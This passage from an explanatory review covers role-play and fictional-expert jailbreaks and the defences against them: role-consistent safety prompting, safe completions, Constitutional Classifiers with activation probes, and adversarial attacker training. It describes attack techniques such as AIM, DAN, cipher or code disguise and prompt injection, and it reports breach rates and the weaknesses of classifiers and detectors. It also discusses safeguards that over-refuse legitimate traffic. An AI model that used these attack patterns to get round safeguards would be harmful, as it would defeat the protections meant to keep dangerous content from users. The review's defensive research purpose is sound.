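When a user writes to the character, the system selects the relevant rules and the most similar examples and adds them to the prompt. The aim is to maximise safety multiplied by consistency with the role, so a low score on either keeps the product low. For example, a stock refusal that scores 1 for safety but 0.1 for consistency would get 0.1, while an answer that scores 0.8 on both would get 0.64.

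The researchers tested DASE on GPT-5.2 and Kimi K2, a large Chinese model. They measured role-playing with RoleBench, which tests a model's instruction-following and knowledge of its role.

| | GPT-5.2 alone | GPT-5.2 with DASE | Kimi K2 alone | Kimi K2 with DASE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoleBench score | 23.36 | 35.60 | 24.61 | 35.42 |
| Plain harmful requests refused | 97.16% | 97.84% | 96.13% | 97.40% |
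| Jailbreaks refused | 79.55% | 84.00% | 62.50% | 78.33% |

Both models improved on all three measures, so there isn't always a trade-off between safety and acting. Most of the improvement in acting came from the examples. When the researchers removed them, Kimi's RoleBench score fell to 26.51, close to where it started. The automated attacks were responsible for most of the security improvement, since a version built without them refused only 66.08% of jailbreaks.

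The rules and examples also worked on a model that hadn't produced them. Kimi refused 70.15% of jailbreaks when it used the collection made with GPT-5.2, a lower rate than with its own collection. The operators of a service that adds characters every day would also want to know how well a collection protects untested characters.

The jailbreak figures provide little evidence about evil assistants or fictional experts. Liao and colleagues list AIM among their attacks, but the reported results cover only two others, which hide the request in a cipher or in computer code. The gains were also uneven. With DASE, GPT-5.2 refused every request hidden in code, but its refusal rate for requests in cipher rose only from 63.5% to 68%.

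A smaller experiment is more relevant because its attacks targeted the characters themselves. The strongest version of the automated attacker wrote 100 malicious requests. The model refused 62% of them without DASE and 76% with its most developed version. It still didn't refuse about a quarter of the requests, even though DASE had developed against the same kind of attacker.

The study also didn't measure over-refusal. In a murder mystery, a player might reasonably ask the suspect whether he poisoned the wine, and a rule against discussing poison could spoil the game. The RoleBench score doesn't show whether villains became more convincing, because its ten roles include non-villains such as Stephen Hawking.

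In the researchers' main example, a user says they want an enemy to suffer and asks for an undetectable poison. D'Artagnan, the musketeer, calls poison a coward's weapon. Freddy Krueger, the killer from the *Nightmare on Elm Street* films, mocks the request and tells the user to use claws instead. Neither gives any instructions, and in a horror game Freddy's answer is much better than a notice about safety guidelines. But if the user really wants to hurt someone, an in-character reply that encourages a different kind of violence is a poor response.

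### When the model should leave the role

A service can specify in advance what should interrupt a role-play. *RoleFUZZER* (2026), which tests whether models keep to a role's written specification, includes an example for an undead king in a game. The king should normally treat the world as real and turn questions about the game into questions about his realm. He must calm the scene immediately if the player uses the safeword "lantern", asks to stop, says they are under 18 or shows real distress. Mocking the player for this, or treating the safeword as a weakness to exploit, counts as a clear breach.

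This rule protects players from a scene that has become too much for them. It wouldn't stop a calm player who wants the king to explain how to make a weapon. That case depends more on the model developer's rules.

OpenAI publishes such rules in its Model Spec, which it describes as its formal framework for model behaviour (*Inside our approach to the Model Spec*, 2026). In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) tells its models to obey developers and users unless an instruction falls into specific categories requiring a refusal or a "safe completion", an answer that helps only as far as is safe. OpenAI's examples of how following instructions can cause harm include giving advice that helps a user carry out a violent act.

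In role-play, this general rule would make "play a ruthless smuggler" an instruction like any other. The smuggler's wickedness wouldn't be a reason to refuse, so he could answer some questions and still decline to explain something dangerous.

The user's age matters too, especially in companion apps. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) introduced principles for users aged 13 to 17. An update on 18 August 2026 clarified which relational interactions with teenagers are appropriate, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026). A romance that is acceptable for an adult may be wrong for a 15-year-old even if it contains no dangerous information.

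### Depicting expertise without giving instructions

Suppose a novelist asks for a scene in which a gang forces a chemist, Marta, to make a poison. In the scene, Marta stops before she reaches the bench and tells the guard to put out his cigarette. She sees that somebody has moved her glassware in the night, and she throws away a week's work because she no longer trusts it. The guard thinks she is stalling. Her hands are steady until he mentions her son's school.

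The reader now knows that Marta is skilled, frightened and working for her son's sake. Her expertise comes across in what she notices and what she refuses to risk. The scene gives no ingredients, quantities, temperatures or steps, so it would not help anyone make a poison.

One way to check such a scene is to replace the poison with an invented substance. This would remove any working recipe but leave Marta's fear and competence intact, because they never depended on the chemistry. If a user insists on the real substance and the exact amounts, the extra detail probably serves some purpose other than the story.

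Marta also has a reason to keep the method secret, because the gang needs her alive only while nobody else knows it. Fictional-expert jailbreaks give a character a motive to share dangerous knowledge, but a writer or a service can just as easily give her a motive to withhold it. If the guard demands the recipe, her refusal can raise the tension instead of ending the scene.

Some novelists want technical accuracy, and much of it is harmless. Marta can wear the right gloves, complain about the ventilation and be bored by hours of waiting. The difficult cases involve details that are individually harmless but add up to a method over a long conversation. A service would have to consider everything the character has revealed, because there may be no single answer that looks like an instruction.

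The distinction is much less useful for fictional advocates. A chemist can seem competent without teaching any chemistry, but a bigot's convincing speech is itself bigoted persuasion that anyone can copy out of the story. A fantasy game may be able to replace the real target with an invented people, but a novel about a real historical movement may need the real one. The service then has to judge how persuasive the speech needs to be and whether anyone in the scene gets a chance to answer it.

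## Safeguards that judge the content and ignore the character

A working method for making a poison is equally dangerous whether it comes from Marta the chemist, AIM or the model speaking as itself. A developer can therefore check what the user asks for and what the model writes without deciding who is supposed to be speaking. In Marta's scene, this check should allow the descriptions of her fear and the moved glassware, and block only the ingredients and quantities. The check doesn't have to recognise the jailbreak, so inventing a new character shouldn't help an attacker much.

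### Where checking the content fails

The check works only if the harm is visible in the text. Reading the whole conversation can catch a method spread over many harmless answers, but the user can continue in a new one. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI now has a safeguard that combines warning signs from several conversations.

Sometimes the harm depends on what the user plans to do. A courier and a burglar might ask, in the same words, when people on a certain street are usually out. A filter that checks only the text has to treat them alike. Verified access could help with some professional questions, but most everyday questions have no matching credential.

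Content checks also work poorly on fictional advocates, because judging a bigot's speech requires knowing the story around it, which these checks ignore. They are therefore best suited to technical instructions, and Anthropic designed the systems below to stop information about weapons.

### How the classifiers work

A classifier here is a model that labels text instead of continuing it. An input classifier reads the user's prompt and can block it before the main model answers. An output classifier reads the answer as the main model writes it and can stop it partway.

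Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe how Anthropic built a pair of these:

1. The researchers write a "constitution", a list in plain language of permitted and restricted content. For chemical weapons, explaining school chemistry is permitted and purifying restricted chemicals is not.
2. A language model without safety training writes requests in each category, with harmful and harmless answers.
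3. The researchers vary these examples by translating them, rewording them and putting them inside known jailbreaks. A language model also invents new attacks.
4. They train the classifiers on all of this, together with a large pool of harmless text.

The third step matters most for characters. The classifier trains on the same request in many disguises, always with the same label, so it should learn to ignore the disguise. Persona-invariant training has a similar aim, but it changes the main model instead of adding a second one.

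After every token, the output classifier estimates how likely it is that the complete answer will be harmful, and the answer stops if an estimate exceeds a set threshold. If the threshold is 0.6 and the first three estimates for a harmless answer would be 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2, the answer stops at the second token, before the third estimate can correct the mistake. The researchers therefore gradually shift the training from the individual estimates to the highest estimate so far (0.1, 0.7, 0.7), so that the penalty for a brief false alarm matches its effect in use.

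### The first version

Sharma and colleagues were mainly worried about universal jailbreaks, single methods that get detailed answers to nearly every question in a field. They give DAN as an example. Making a weapon takes many steps, so someone without training would need reliable help with most of them.

Researchers invited 405 people to attack a prototype, and about 183 took an active part. They were offered up to $15,000 per report for getting it to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers estimated that participants spent 4,720 hours on the task (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions with even half the detail that an unrestricted model would give. When the researchers required detail similar to the unrestricted model's, no report answered more than five.

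Participants tried role-play and DAN-style templates, but the paper gives no separate success rate for either. It does report that some established universal jailbreaks were absent from the successful attacks, and that these jailbreaks leave the harmful request undisguised. One would expect this from a filter that judges the request regardless of the text around it.

The paper also estimates how much the remaining weaknesses would help an attacker. Based on the best participant's results, it assumes a 60% chance of a detailed answer at each step of a process. The chance of detailed answers to ten steps in a row would then be 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. The estimate is optimistic for the defender because it treats the steps as independent, but a method that works on one question is more likely to work on the next.

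The prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, which was far too strict for real use. For the next version, the researchers expanded the list of permitted content, adjusted the thresholds and used a smaller model. In automated tests on chemical weapons, Claude 3.5 Sonnet blocked 95% of jailbreak attempts with the new classifiers and 14% without them. Refusals in a sample of 5,000 real conversations rose by 0.38 percentage points, and running the model took 23.7% more computation. The increase in false refusals was more noticeable for chemistry questions.

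### The 2026 successor

The first design could miss exchanges that look harmful only when the prompt and answer are read together, because its output classifier never saw the prompt. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaced the separate input and output classifiers with an exchange classifier, which reads the answer alongside the prompt. It was harder to fool but took 50% more compute to run.

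Screening traffic with a lighter classifier first reduces the compute needed. This classifier checks everything and passes only what looks suspicious, about 10% of traffic, to a second classifier. It can be overcautious because a false alarm leads to another check, not a refusal. The first classifier uses about a third as much compute as the second, so together they use roughly 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 times as much as running the second on everything.

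The final version replaces the cheap classifier with a linear probe, which calculates a score from the main model's own activations:

score = σ(W · ψ + b)

Here ψ is the list of activations at one token, W and b are learned numbers, and σ converts the result to a value between 0 and 1. The main model already computes these activations, so the probe adds almost no computation. For a model with 27 billion parameters, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the probe takes about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

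Training averages the probe's results over 16 tokens so that one odd word doesn't trigger it, and gives the most weight to the tokens that the probe scores as most likely harmful. Harmful exchanges often begin innocently, and without this weighting the probe would learn to treat innocent openings as evidence of harm.

The probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier, and the system combines the two results before deciding. The combination works better than either alone because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes. The table compares the four designs. A "serious breach" is a method that got the model to answer more than five of eight weapons questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers.

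| Design | Computing cost, relative to the first | Serious breaches found | Breaches per 1,000 attempts | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage classifier | 27.8% | 5 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe and classifier | 3.5% | 1 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The reduction in compute is clear, but the improvement in security over the two-stage design isn't. People made about 198,000 attempts on the final system over an estimated 1,736 hours. At the two-stage design's breach rate, that many attempts would produce 1.7 breaches on average, and one or none about half the time, so finding just one is weak evidence that the final system is safer. It is still a good result, and no method answered all eight questions at that level of detail. Experts outside the bounty programme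 did find universal jailbreaks for the two-stage design, with substantial effort and automated tools.

Cunningham and colleagues compare their final system's refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% reported in 2025. Their own version of the older design refused only 0.073% of traffic, so most of the improvement came before the final system. The final system also refused slightly more traffic than the two-stage one.

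Cunningham's best probe missed only about 1.4% of a set of jailbreaks from people whose attempts had never been used in training, while the probes of Kirch and colleagues did badly on attack methods absent from their training data. Kirch's probes had to predict from the prompt alone whether a jailbreak would work. Cunningham's keeps running while the model writes its answer, and recognising a harmful answer is probably easier than predicting one.

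### Why most alarms can be false

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 100 are attacks. Its detector catches 95% of attacks (its recall) and wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless requests (its false-positive rate).

- Attacks flagged: 100 × 0.95 = 95
- Harmless requests flagged: 999,900 × 0.005 ≈ 5,000
- Share of flags that are right: 95 ÷ 5,095 ≈ 2%

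Catching all 100 attacks would still leave the share of correct flags at about 2%. Reducing the false-positive rate to 0.05% would leave about 500 harmless requests flagged, and 16% of flags would be correct.

In the first example, a company that banned every flagged user would ban about 50 innocent people for each attacker, assuming one request per person. Blocking only the flagged answer, or sending it to a second classifier, does much less damage. A role-playing service would need to measure its own false-positive rate, because its users write about murders and poisons much more often than average chatbot users.

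### Telling a detector about role-play

Another approach is to look for the jailbreak itself. Giarrusso and colleagues tested whether GPT-5 detects jailbreaks better when its instructions include their classification of jailbreak types, one of which is role-play.

The test conversations came from 48 students who attacked Minerva-7B, a small Italian model, mostly in Italian. Impersonation and fiction appeared in about half of the 1,364 conversations and succeeded in 15.1% of those, compared with 6.4% when the students used no technique. The researchers selected 91 successful attacks, showed GPT-5 the user's side of each and asked it whether the user was attempting a jailbreak.

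GPT-5 detected 65.9% of the attacks without the classification and 78.0% with it. It caught 13 attacks it had previously missed and missed 2 it had previously caught, a difference that chance doesn't easily explain. GPT-5 still had difficulty naming the techniques. With the classification, it identified on average only 26% of the broad types present, up from 22%.

The main problem is that all 91 conversations were attacks. A detector that called everything a jailbreak would have scored 100%, and a long list of tricks might just make GPT-5 more suspicious. The base-rate example shows how serious a problem that could be. Without harmless conversations, the test can't show whether the classification helps GPT-5 recognize jailbreaks or only makes it flag more conversations. The results also aren't broken down by technique, so they don't show whether GPT-5 became better at spotting role-play.

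Many games and stories also use role-play, so a detector that recognizes role-play still has to check the content. Safeguards that judge only the content avoid this disadvantage.

### Training against newly generated attacks

A fixed collection of attacks soon becomes outdated, so OpenAI trains an attacker alongside the models it attacks. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo et al., 2026) describes rewarding the attacker when its attack succeeds and the defender for resisting and finishing its original task. As the defender improves, the attacker has to find new methods. Training against several defenders at once kept the attacker from relying on a single method.

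OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. The reported improvements concern prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions that conflict with those of the model's developer or user, for example in a web page that the model reads. In one set of these tests, fewer than 4% of GPT-Red's attacks on GPT-5.6 succeeded. On one difficult class of attack, resistance rose from 5.2% in GPT-5.1 to 95.9% in GPT-5.6. The two models differ in more than this training, so it may not account for the whole improvement.

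The gains also extended to attacks that weren't in the training data. The researchers trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of one set of attacks and tested it on the stronger half. They also held back whole datasets, and all of coding, for testing. Its resistance ended above 50% on these tests, with a high of 89%.

These results are only limited evidence about jailbreaks that use characters. Wallace and colleagues count fictional role-play as a way to get harmful content, and they also trained GPT-Red on such jailbreaks. A judge scored how close the defender's answer came to the most harmful possible one, and the attacker got no credit for an attack that already contained the dangerous information. But GPT-Red had less training on these jailbreaks than on prompt injection, and the paper doesn't report how well GPT-5.6 resists them. Nobody has yet published a test in which an attacker keeps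 inventing characters, but the method could plausibly help, since such an attacker would test a model more severely than the fixed set of personas that Li and colleagues used.

### Answering safely instead of refusing

A model that recognises a dangerous request can give a safe completion instead of refusing outright, helping only with the parts that are safe. A novelist could then get Marta's scene without the method.

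*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes how to train this behaviour. Ordinary refusal training teaches a model to judge from the prompt whether the user means harm, then either comply or decline. Safe-completion training scores the model on its answer instead. The more serious the harm in the answer, the more reward the model loses. It gains reward for being helpful, either directly or by offering a safe alternative.

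Judging the content makes the character less important in principle, because the same instructions get the same penalty whichever character speaks them. It also does less harm when the system misjudges the user than a flat refusal, which would leave an honest novelist without help, or full compliance, which would give a dishonest one all the instructions.

The paper compares GPT-5, which had this training, with the earlier o3. GPT-5 was safer on requests that could have harmless or harmful uses, its remaining failures were less severe, and it was much more helpful. As with GPT-Red, the two models differ in other ways besides this training, although the paper also reports controlled experiments.

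A patient user may be able to combine partial answers, a risk that refusals don't carry. *ALTSTEER* (2026) proposes a more cautious version, which keeps the refusal but adds an explanation and a constructive alternative. That is probably enough for a direct request for a weapon, but in Marta's case it would be worse than a partial answer, since most of what the novelist wants is harmless.

### What the newest tests report

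GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, appears much harder to jailbreak than its predecessor. OpenAI reports that the model refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

The system card describes two kinds of jailbreak test. One uses a fixed set of prompts about biology, violence and cybersecurity, half of them from an attacker model not used in training. The other uses attackers that adapt over several turns, and the model passes only if it resists every attempt. OpenAI ran both without the classifiers it uses in production, so they measure the resistance of the model alone, not the whole service.

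OpenAI cautions that attacker models wrote the fixed prompts to jailbreak earlier GPT models, so those models should be expected to score lower. If the cyber set was made the same way, the gap between 59% and 91.5% overstates how much the newer model has improved against attacks designed for it.

OpenAI also trained Astra to refuse a wider range of requests from users the company has flagged as potentially high-risk, according to its *Safety overview* (2026). This could help when a request's wording alone doesn't reveal its purpose, but the base-rate problem applies here too, and a wrongly flagged researcher would get a less useful model.

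Independent tests don't yet show whether the type of character matters. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tested Anthropic's Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 with four families of automated attack and 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories of harm. It varied the attack algorithm and the kind of harm, but not the type of character. The *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5* from MLCommons, an industry consortium, compares how safely systems respond before and after a jailbreak. No system earned the top safety grade of "Excellent", and three earned "Very Good". MLCommons removed the systems' names, so readers can't use the results to choose between them.

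Neither OpenAI's jailbreak results for Astra nor MLCommons' summary gives a separate figure for role-play. A model could therefore score well overall and still be vulnerable to fictional experts, or score poorly because of other attacks even though fictional experts no longer work on it. OpenAI could check this by labelling its existing attacks by character type and reporting each type's success rate with and without the production classifiers.
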